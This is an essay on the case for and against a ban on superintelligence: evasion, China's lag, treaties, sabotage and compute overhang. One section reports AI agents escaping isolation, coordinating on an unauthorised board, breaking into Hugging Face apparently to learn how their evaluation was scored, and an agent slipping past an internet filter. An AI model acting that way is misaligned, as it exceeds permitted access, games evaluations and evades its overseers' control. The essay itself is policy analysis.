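Whether a ban that some developers evade still reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on three probabilities. The first, a, is the chance of catastrophe if today's leading developers build superintelligence. The second, b, is the chance of catastrophe if the developers who replace them build it. The third, p, is the chance that the replacements succeed while the ban lasts. Assuming the leaders would have succeeded without a ban, and ignoring what happens after it ends, the ban lowers the risk when p × b is less than a. If b is 60 per cent, the ban helps only when p is below about 17 per cent if a is 10 per cent, or below about 83 per cent if a is 50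 per cent. For someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, a and b are equal, so it makes no difference how careful the replacements are.

### From Belrose's essay to the American bill

Nora Belrose was early to lay out the argument in full, in 2023. She thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely, because each country could gain enormous wealth and military power by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. The treaty against chemical weapons didn't reassure her, because she thought advanced AI would be far more useful to an army than chemical weapons.

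She then predicted that illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would train models remotely on chips in countries without a pause. The least safety-conscious researchers would join foreign companies, often without leaving home. Governments that had not paused would spend more on AI to get ahead during the pause, and legal companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. As those outside the pause caught up, political pressure to end it would grow.

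Belrose was optimistic that developers could make advanced AI safe by testing and correcting one model after another, so in the terms above she thought *a* was low. Readers who think the leading developers' work is very dangerous have less reason to fear the work moving to other developers. Her prediction about remote training also depends on some country outside the pause having a large data centre and being willing to rent it out.

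The argument has changed little since. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats the group's earlier claim that an effective moratorium would need every government and "every firm in the computer industry" to cooperate. That overstates the requirement as long as frontier training takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which most computer companies don't have. Companies can make a similar argument about themselves. According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories slow down together but said one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less.

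Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, applied the argument to the Sanders–Casar bill. He said that China would not stop just because the United States did, so the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". A lead in AI is an advantage only if whoever holds it can control the resulting systems, which many supporters of a ban doubt. His claim about risk doesn't depend on that, but it ignores any benefit from delay. Castro also called many of the most dire risks speculative and wanted safety research to proceed alongside the development of more capable systems.

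Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, objects to "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI". He thinks such a ban is too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also calls the bill naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, a difficulty he says would let authoritarians game the rules. He thinks the bill neglects present harms as well.

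Marcus still accepts much of what the sponsors want. He says the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, until people know much more about regulation and alignment, and that it certainly needs an AI agency. He also recommends a standard proposed by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, companies could continue to develop narrow tools and systems well below the frontier, but could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight.

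Marcus prefers Aguirre's standard because companies could meet it, whereas only another act of Congress could lift the bill's ban. But if the United States alone adopted the standard, foreign companies could overtake American ones until somebody met it. The standard therefore addresses the ban's permanence better than the problem of the United States acting alone. The bill's ban would apply even without the international agreements that its sponsors want.

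### If only the United States stopped

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Two measurements from 2026 suggest a similar gap. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, put the gap on cyber tasks alone at four to seven months. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so these figures roughly indicate how far behind it is. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* says the top Chinese models are several months or more behind.

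A lag of six months means the follower is now where the leader was six months ago. If the leader stopped, the follower could take longer than six months to catch up, because part of the follower's speed comes from the leader. Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers and learn from its successes which ideas are worth trying. If the leader stops, they gradually run out of things to copy.

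*Agreements Have a Clock* models this. The follower's monthly progress is the sum of its own research and what it copies from the leader, and copying closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first, copying accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. The 12 months is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, and the paper's author, the economist Li Gan, chose the other numbers to fit it. A follower with as much compute as the leader would take 4.4 months.

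A follower that caught up with the leader would not yet have a superintelligence. In the model, the leader starts with a system that can automate machine-learning engineering and, at full speed, takes 18 months to produce one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower that relied on copying would be moving at only about a quarter of the leader's original speed when it caught up. The dates in the last column come from continuing the same equation past that point.

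| | Follower draws level | First system to surpass human scientists in every field |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | Doesn't happen | Month 18 |
| Leader stops, follower has relied mostly on copying | Month 12 | About month 48 |
| Leader stops, follower has the leader's compute | Month 4.4 | About month 20 |

With these numbers, a unilateral ban would delay the most dangerous systems by two and a half years in one case and two months in the other, and the follower would build them in both. The model also assumes that the follower learns half as much from a month of safety research as the leader does, so it partly assumes the selection argument. The figures are illustrative, but they show that the value of a unilateral halt depends on how much the follower can do by itself.

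China is currently somewhere between the two cases. Anthropic says democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, although it is an American developer with an interest in keeping that lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China as very far behind in chip production and pursuing a "fast follow" strategy. But in written testimony to a US House committee, the researcher Kyle Chan argued that copying American models can't fully explain China's progress. Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine, so they could probably keep making progress without an American leader, though more slowly.

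For the work to move, other developers would also need to want to build superintelligence. Brookings says Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about matching humans' general intelligence. Chinese companies may have other aims, and ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* notes that Alibaba openly pursues superintelligence. An American halt might persuade the Chinese government to restrain such companies, or to back them in the hope of building superintelligence first.

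Domestic rules milder than a ban could also backfire. In Gan's model, a monthly limit on risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the worldwide risk if the follower is racing. The limit slows the leader most in the final months, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems. Cutting off the follower's chips, or its access to the leader's methods, makes it take longer to catch up.

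Most advocates agree with critics that a country should not stop alone. ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, calls a domestic ban on data centres unilateral disarmament. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter protests that "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" and quotes the activist group PauseAI asking for a treaty that China must also sign. A few advocates defend a unilateral pause, arguing that rivals would progress more slowly without American research to imitate. The 48-month case supports their position, provided that people use the extra time to make the follower's system safer as well as their own.

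### Would a campaign for a treaty produce a national ban?

Advocates could ask for a treaty and get a national law instead. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the most likely result in *Press Play To Continue*, which addressed people who already fear an AI catastrophe. He made the argument in spring 2026, after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop data centre construction.

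Leicht argues that a pause could pass Congress only with support from a broad coalition that is also worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies. Most of those causes have larger lobbies than catastrophic risk does, so their priorities would prevail when negotiators had to drop something. Politicians would want a result before the presidential primaries. They could write a domestic pause fairly quickly, whereas a treaty would take years of diplomacy with governments that disagree about both AI and America. Leicht expects them to pass the domestic part, campaign on it and promise to deal with the international part later.

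Leicht thinks a partly successful ban would be worse than none, because chips, money and researchers would gather in another country, and voters in democracies would lose much of their influence over AI. He acknowledges that the data-centre bill would restrict chip exports, but says this wouldn't stop supply chains from moving or other countries from pooling the chips they already had. Even a nearly complete treaty wouldn't satisfy him, because a single country that stayed out could become a haven for AI development.

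A supporter of a pause replied in June 2026 that this prediction requires an odd situation in which people worried about extinction are influential enough to make a pause popular but too weak to affect its contents. The supporter expected national security officials to strongly oppose a unilateral pause, and the president to either veto it or negotiate an international one. The supporter also said that some campaigners would welcome even the delay from a data-centre moratorium.

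Leicht thought the rescue by security officials would need an odd balance of power. The officials would have to be strong enough to hold up a popular law for months or years of negotiation, yet unable or unwilling to kill it. A movement that could win over 60 senators might well win over the president too. By contrast, he saw nothing strange in campaigners who could damage their own cause but couldn't steer a much larger movement.

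The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September fits Leicht's prediction fairly well. Its domestic rules are detailed, but its international part relies on agreements the government may never get. The administration opposes the bill, as the June reply suggested it would, so the bill is good evidence of what legislators find easy to draft but much weaker evidence of what they would enact.

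Congress could avoid a unilateral ban by writing a law that takes effect only once China and other named countries have similar rules. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty similarly can't take effect until 44 listed countries ratify it. It has never come into force because several of those countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The treaty may still have helped, since only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon in the first quarter of this century. A conditional ban on superintelligence would keep the United States from stopping alone, but any country on the list could block the ban by not adopting similar rules.

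### Who could carry on outside a treaty?

If China stayed out, it would be the obvious place for the work to continue. It has skilled researchers and a large stock of chips. Huawei's expected 2026 output alone would be enough for several of the 90-day training runs described earlier. If China and the United States both joined but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

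A developer that moved to a country outside the agreement would need advanced chips. Few companies can make them, so MIRI argues that no outside country could produce them if the United States, its close allies and China all joined. The work would therefore be most likely to move to countries that already have large numbers of chips.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Either full order would have the computing power of nearly 90,000 H100s, more than the 64,000 needed for the 90-day run. The licences came with security conditions, and Washington has considerable leverage over both countries because they depend heavily on American technology and protection. Without new supplies, an outsider's chips would gradually wear out and become obsolete, so the danger would be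 greatest in the first few years.

Criminals would find frontier training much harder than Belrose's essay suggests. They might be able to afford it. The FBI says North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange in February 2025, enough to buy three-quarters of the 64,000 chips at the treaty's prices. But criminals would also have to find someone to sell them the chips, and then run a 90-megawatt site without anyone noticing. They can already misuse published models, and stopping new training would not prevent that. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that Chinese hackers have used such a model against Taiwanese government websites.

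People could cross borders more easily than chips. MIRI worries that even a few experts could greatly help a programme in a country outside the treaty. The draft treaty's rule against assisting banned research would therefore apply to people from member states even when they are abroad, and researchers who moved to continue their work would risk arrest. Paying former AI developers to do safer work would also raise the price of hiring them away. The threat of arrest should deter employees who want to go home one day. It would do little to deter researchers who are citizens of the outside country, and a ban might then restrict scientists' travel as well as their research.

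### Rewards and sanctions

Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would encourage other countries to join by offering supervised access to its chips, technical help and a contribution to their monitoring costs. Countries that refused would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and members could ban imports of their AI services. An import ban would prevent a company with lax safety rules from undercutting its competitors in member states.

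The same methods might work without the superpowers. In a post on LessWrong, Eva B presents a plan for middle powers to restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with every non-member, including the United States and China. They would have some leverage, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply equipment and parts that both superpowers need. But several of these governments rely on American military protection and would hesitate to impose a chip embargo on the United States.

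Nuclear sanctions have a mixed record. MIRI cites the crippling sanctions North Korea suffered after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea still built the bomb. The Free Beacon notes that four countries have joined the five recognised nuclear powers since the treaty, and argues that American promises of protection did far more to limit the spread. Three of those four, India, Israel and Pakistan, never signed, and Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty took effect in 1970. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty and American protection together seem to have kept the number low. A ban on superintelligence, however, might fail if even one country stayed out as India, Israel and Pakistan did.

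### Sabotage and the risk of war

Miotti, who founded ControlAI, doesn't think a ban needs a world regulator. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes a coalition of strong countries that would each ban superintelligence at home and use the West's control of chips and "credible deterrence" to keep everyone else from building it. The deterrence is credible only if others believe the coalition would act.

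Under the draft treaty, members could freeze assets, refuse visas, appeal to the UN Security Council and, in extreme cases, launch cyberattacks or military strikes. Under the limits listed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a country would have to explain publicly why it was attacking, minimise harm to others and stop once the dangerous work stopped. It could use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, and the Executive Council would review whether the action was necessary and proportionate. The threat would also apply to a member that withdrew after giving the required 12 months' notice. Such a country might be the most dangerous outsider, since it could have had large data centres when it joined.

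In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival states would sabotage one another's attempts to build superintelligence even without a treaty. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that built a superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system, so they would have good reason to disable the project first. Each country would hold back because it would expect its rivals to do this.

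*Superintelligence Strategy* describes escalating measures that states could take against a rival's AI project. They start with spying on developers, then move to covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or making its training go slightly wrong. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that defenders could do little, because nobody can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It recommends putting data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary users.

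The paper offers this partly as an alternative to a voluntary moratorium, which it argues states would abandon without a threat of force. But the same threat could support a ban, and it would apply to countries that never signed one. It could also restrain a powerful country that would ignore sanctions.

Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear line, since everybody knows when a city has been destroyed, but governments would disagree about when an AI project had become intolerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors want countries to make their readiness to attack common knowledge, but they also recommend covert methods that leave few signs. A developer that mistook sabotage for faulty chips would repair them and carry on. There is also a risk that a government would blame an ordinary chip failure on sabotage and retaliate against an innocent country.

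Past attacks on nuclear programmes mostly delayed them. Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor helped push Iraq's programme into hiding. Delays like these might let research on controlling AI catch up, but a coalition would have to keep attacking, and each attack could start a war.

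*If Anyone Builds It* says that saving the human race would justify limited military action, or even war if the other country chose to escalate. Suppose bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that killed a tenth of humanity. The expected loss would be 0.5 per cent of humanity, so on a simple count of lives the strike would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the project killing everyone by more than 0.5 percentage points. Many people who fear superintelligence would put the danger far above that. The government under attack presumably wouldn't, or it would have stopped the project itself, so it would see the strike as unprovoked.

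### Are the present leaders careful?

The selection argument is much weaker if the companies a ban would stop are already reckless. The best-documented test of this is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when agents from OpenAI, a leading developer, broke into the company from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July, more than a week after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

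METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

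Anthropic, another careful-sounding company, had a similar problem to OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, after the Hugging Face attack had become public.

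OpenAI's next actions support both sides. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk, though the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. On 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training much more widely, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved the October release of its next model, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI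 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

The company published its failures, let outsiders investigate them and gave up a product launch, which a thoroughly reckless company would not have done. But it was not careful either, because it gave hundreds of agents the means to break out before it had secured its tests, and it had not fixed the problem when another agent got through in September. The record is therefore a reason to raise the estimate of a, the danger from the present leaders, but it does not show that a is as high as b. Miotti argues that slowing down, as the heads of several AI companies have proposed, does nothing about the risk of extinction as long as superintelligence remains the goal.

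To estimate b, critics would need similar evidence about the developers who would take over. A foreign laboratory that has reported no such incidents may be more careful, may have models too weak to cause one, or may have had incidents it did not disclose.

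## Would lifting the ban release a sudden jump in capability?

A temporary ban would eventually end even if nobody evaded it. Critics such as Nora Belrose fear that moment because of compute overhang. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), published by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, defines an overhang as how much more capable leading developers could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and the law allowed it. He suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute, so an overhang of two orders of magnitude would let a developer immediately train a model on 100 times as much compute as anyone had used before.

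People have also used the word for the gap between the number of chips needed to train a model and the far smaller number needed to run it. This gap exists with or without a ban. As a commenter at AI Impacts points out, it means that one training run could take the world from having no model of a certain ability to having many copies of one.

### What would build up during a ban

Chip designers would keep improving their products, so each dollar would buy more computation. Most proposed bans would leave inference legal, so factories would keep making chips for it and the world's stock of chips would grow. Researchers could find better methods in small experiments but would have no legal way to try them in a large model.

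Developers might also save money. AI companies now have to pay for successive rounds of research while buying the infrastructure to serve their customers. Hsiao (2026) writes in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a coordinated slowdown could relieve some of this financial pressure.

The argument from overhang then runs as follows:

1. Better chips, more chips, money and untried methods accumulate during the ban.
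2. Developers use them all as soon as the ban ends.
3. For a while, capability rises faster than it would have without a ban.
4. Faster change is more dangerous, because safety researchers get less time with each generation of models and society gets less time to adapt.

Someone who accepts all four premises can still support a ban. To show that the ban was a mistake, a critic also has to argue that the extra danger when the ban ends outweighs whatever the delay achieved.

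### A five-year ban in numbers

Suppose governments ban frontier training for five years and then lift the ban completely. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by 30 per cent a year, the rate Peter Barnett cites, a developer with an unchanged budget could then train on 3.7 times (1.3^5) as much compute as before the ban.

Without a ban, the compute used in training runs would have grown far more than 3.7-fold, because developers have been spending more as well as buying better chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute in the largest runs had grown four- to fivefold a year. At the higher rate, it would grow about 3,100-fold (5^5) in five years.

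The jump would be much bigger if the stock of chips kept growing. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total computing power of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If demand for inference sustained that pace for five years, the stock would be about 390 times as large, and a developer that used the same share of it as before could train on that much more compute. Some companies plan for even faster growth. According to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*, a leaked Google slide set a target for the company's AI compute, which "must double every six months", or grow about 1,000-fold in five years.

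Methods would probably improve more slowly during a ban than the threefold a year that researchers measured before 2023. The table is based on an assumed rate of 1.5-fold a year, which makes any amount of compute 7.6 times as effective after five years. It also gives the growth in effective compute as months of ordinary progress. In an ordinary year, compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Growth by a factor of x therefore equals 12 × log(x)/log(15) months.

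| What developers can use after five years | Growth in compute | Growth in effective compute | Equivalent ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same yearly budget, better chips | 3.7-fold | 28-fold | 15 months |
| Five years of saved budgets spent on one run | 19-fold | 140-fold | 22 months |
| Same share of a chip stock that doubles yearly | 32-fold | 240-fold | 24 months |
| Same share of a chip stock that grows 3.3-fold yearly | 390-fold | 3,000-fold | 35 months |
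| No ban | 3,100-fold | 760,000-fold | 60 months |

Even with the fastest-growing chip stock, developers would end up about two years behind where they would have been without the ban. But a large training run takes only months, so they might make nearly three years of progress in one.

The figure for a world without a ban is probably too high. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 10^27 FLOP or more to train, at least 50 times the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three and a half years earlier. If Astra's compute was close to that minimum, the largest runs have been growing about threefold a year, which would give only 240-fold growth in five years. In that case, a chip stock 390 times larger would let developers return to the old trend in compute with their first run after the ban.

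Cost also makes five more years of fivefold growth unlikely. At the prices in MIRI's treaty, Astra's 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion. Five years of such growth would lead to a run about 3,100 times as large. Even if chips delivered 3.7 times as much computing per dollar by then, the chips for that run would cost about $2.6 trillion. That is more than a third of the $7 trillion that Gartner, a research firm, expects the whole industry to spend on infrastructure through 2030 (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026, *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*).

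Some people have predicted far larger jumps. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 LessWrong post, calculated that training runs could be 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause, multiplying 64 for better chips by 64 for better methods and 8 for bigger budgets. The chip figure assumes that Nvidia would release three generations of graphics cards in three years, each four times as good as the last, but Nvidia usually takes about two years per generation. If chips improved 30 per cent a year and methods threefold a year, with budgets doubling each year as the commenter assumed, training runs would be about 470 times larger. The commenter also said that the largest runs had historically grown threefold a year. If budgets had kept growing at that rate without a pause, the same calculation would give about 1,600.

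### Would developers catch up?

These calculations all assume that a developer with more compute can use it well immediately. Stein-Perlman considers this the main uncertainty and describes two simple models. In one, the capability developers could reach keeps rising during a ban, and they catch up to it once the ban ends. In the other, progress resumes where it stopped, at its old rate, so a five-year ban delays every later system by five years. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

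He suggests imagining that someone in 2018 had trained a model with as much compute as GPT-4 used. That developer would have had the transformer, which was a year old, but little experience of keeping thousands of chips working together and no good rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. The further that model would have fallen short of GPT-4, the more developers depend on things other than compute, and the smaller the jump would be when a ban is lifted.

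Developers get many of those other things from building models. Stein-Perlman expects a 10^28 FLOP training run to go better if the same team did a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, attract staff and investors, produce user data, and speed up research. A ban on training would interrupt most of this, so he thinks a full catch-up is less realistic than the simple model implies. The interruption could be less severe if existing models stayed in use, since they would still bring in revenue and write code.

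More recent modelling suggests that developers could make up almost all the time lost to a short delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is a response from the AI Futures Project to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on slowing frontier AI. It estimates the effect of delaying a pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training, by six weeks while other research continues. The median delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days, so the developer would make up about 94 per cent of the lost time. The team thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

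Lifland also estimated the effect of a company waiting 14 days before using each new model in its own research. Over the whole period in which AI took over that research, these waits would delay full automation of the research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait that slows research is much harder to make up than one that only postpones a large training run.

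If governments banned only the largest training runs, companies could keep testing methods, collecting data and building data centres. One reader of the LessWrong post guessed that such a pause would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem, whereas a pause in all AI research would leave only the part caused by better hardware. MIRI's treaty is closer to a pause in all research, because it would restrict research as well as training runs. The restrictions that most worry defenders of academic freedom would therefore also reduce the jump in capability when the ban was lifted.

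### What happened to other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and concluded that there were none.

He imagined governments banning AI progress worldwide for five years while hardware kept improving, then lifting the ban completely. He looked for precedents in which a technology progressed steadily, paused because of an outside cause such as a law or a war, and then quickly returned to its old trend because an important input had improved in the meantime. He checked the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly record cost and production over time, and 21 case studies of sudden technological progress that AI Impacts had compiled. He looked at several hundred graphs in all, and also considered technologies that governments had banned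 and later allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years but never quite returned to the pre-war trend before progress stopped again. Heninger adds that few people put much money into fast cars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner and made the rise more gradual.

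On a graph, progress in optical cables looks even more like an overhang, with a pause and then a rapid return to trend. But the pause had a technical cause. Engineers needed three separate improvements before the next generation of cable would work, whereas most earlier generations had needed only one.

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Factories improved during those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so production might have become suddenly cheaper when the ban ended. Heninger couldn't find comparable cost figures. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sharp fall in price.

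People expect little overhang in other technologies, such as nuclear power. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped drive up costs. Supporters of nuclear power argue that looser rules could make reactors ten times cheaper. A complete catch-up to the old cost trend would make them about a million times cheaper, though Heninger admits that the trend would probably not have lasted that long.

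He offers three explanations for the lack of overhangs. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. For example, the biologists who stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 resumed under stricter rules. A ban also makes a technology look less promising, so investors leave quickly and skilled people leave more slowly. Finally, a ban can hold back the input if the banned technology was one of the main sources of demand for it. He still considers an overhang plausible after a pause on AI, but he concludes that AI would more likely advance at its old speed or more slowly, if the pause ended at all.

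Very few technologies have stopped for an outside reason and then started again, so the several hundred graphs Heninger looked through might contain only a handful of real tests. In one of them, the speed record, something like an overhang appeared.

A commenter at AI Impacts also objected to his study on the grounds that most technologies advance only as fast as people can do research on them, but AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The recent shortage of chips supports the view that compute is the limit. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic was restricting access to its tools at busy times and that OpenAI had closed its video generator to free computing power. The price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen about 30 per cent since the previous November.

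AI has had a hardware overhang before, though no ban caused it. Nvidia spent years improving graphics chips for video games. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards to train a neural network called AlexNet. Its error rate in a leading image-recognition contest was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. The researchers also needed more than a million labelled images, so better chips were only part of the reason for the improvement.

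Jet engines and gaming cards both improved because other customers, airlines and gamers, were paying for them. AI companies are now the main buyers of the most advanced chips, so a ban on training would remove some of the money that improves those chips. How much it removed would depend on spending on inference, which means running models that are already trained. If companies and households kept buying more AI services, their spending would fund chip improvements in the same way.

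Warship treaties are a less reassuring precedent. From 1922 until the end of 1936, they limited the number and size of battleships and aircraft carriers, but designers kept improving aircraft. The US Navy had seven large carriers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, and it commissioned 17 more of a single class before Japan surrendered. The war caused this surge, rather than the end of the treaties. But a war, or the fear that a rival was cheating, is also a plausible reason for governments to drop a ban on superintelligence. They would then spend as much as they could, and the reasons Heninger gives for a slow restart would mostly no longer apply.

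### Would safety researchers have less time?

People use overhang to support several different conclusions. The LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates four:

- a pause would do more harm than good;
- a pause would help less than it first appears;
- campaigning for a pause would damage the reputation of its supporters;
- the same effort would achieve more elsewhere.

A pause could help less than expected and still be worth having. The last two claims are more about campaigners' choices than about AI. Only the claim of net harm, if true, would mean that a successful pause is worse than no pause.

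According to the post, anyone who claims that a pause would do net harm must also believe two things. The first is that researchers will learn most about alignment from models that are close to superhuman. The second is that capability would rebound so fast after the pause that researchers would know less about alignment at a given level of capability than they would have without a pause.

The author sets aside the belief about where researchers learn most and disputes the rebound. A pause would reduce investment in chips, factories, research and training tools all at once, and many of the missing steps have to happen in order. For example, a factory has to be built before its chips can go into a data centre. Commenters replied that demand from video games and inference would keep the chip industry growing, and that the main limits on better hardware are expertise and manufacturing capacity.

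This example uses the table's largest jump, 35 months of stored-up progress. Suppose dangerous systems are 48 months of ordinary progress away, and safety researchers learn most during the last 24. A ban begins now and lasts five years. When it ends, the stored-up progress arrives evenly over the next year, and then the ordinary pace resumes. Dangerous systems appear 85 months from now instead of 48, a delay of more than three years, but the period when researchers learn most shrinks from 24 months to about 17.

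Researchers have lost seven months of close study and gained 44 months with weaker models. By this measure, the ban helps them unless one month near the end is worth more than about six earlier months. If dangerous systems are only 30 months away, developers reach them during the jump. The most useful period then shrinks to eight months, and the ban does harm if a late month is worth more than about three and a half early ones. People who think researchers can learn little from weak models will put the ratio higher than that, while those who think the hard problems are mathematical may put it near one, which would make almost any delay helpful.

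*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the If Anyone Builds It campaign, rejects the idea that steady, rapid progress is the safe alternative. According to the campaign, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited overhang in 2023 as a reason to move quickly, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His later conduct may be evidence about his motives, but it doesn't show whether the overhang argument is sound.

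The campaign mainly argues that capability can cross a threshold even if no one pauses development. Humans evolved gradually from apes, yet changed the world too quickly for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, after which thousands of faster systems could run on the same hardware. When a large training run ended, its chips would also be free to run copies of the new model.

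If such thresholds exist, steady progress offers less protection than critics of a pause assume. But they would also make a jump after a ban more dangerous, because developers could cross a threshold before anyone had studied the models just below it. The campaign's argument therefore supports a ban that lasts until researchers know how to control superintelligence, rather than one that ends on a fixed date.

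### Lifting a ban slowly

Stein-Perlman recommends thinking about what follows a limit on compute before imposing it. Governments could raise the limit gradually, or replace it with audits and safety tests of each large run. If the limit started at the size of the last run before the ban and tripled each year, developers would need more than five years to use a 390-fold increase in compute, or about two and a half years if the limit rose tenfold each year.

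But a limit on compute wouldn't hold back better methods. In their first legal run, developers could use everything they had discovered during the ban, and in the table's example that alone equals about nine months of progress. Regulators could compensate by starting the limit at about an eighth of the old size. But they would have to estimate how much methods had improved, and companies would have good reason to keep their best ideas secret until the ban ended.

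Lifting the ban gradually would also require inspectors, who by then would be monitoring far more chips. They would have to enforce a limit that most developers could easily exceed, after voters had heard that the emergency was over.

A ban might also end without a plan. Stein-Perlman mentions laws that expire without renewal, courts that strike them down, and governments that are alarmed by a rival's progress. Legislators could prepare for expiry by writing the schedule into the law, so that the limit would rise slowly unless they voted otherwise. This would not help if a court struck down the whole law, and an alarmed government would probably repeal the schedule.

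Another way to slow the restart is to make developers wait between generations of models. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait. His team would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to agree on a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

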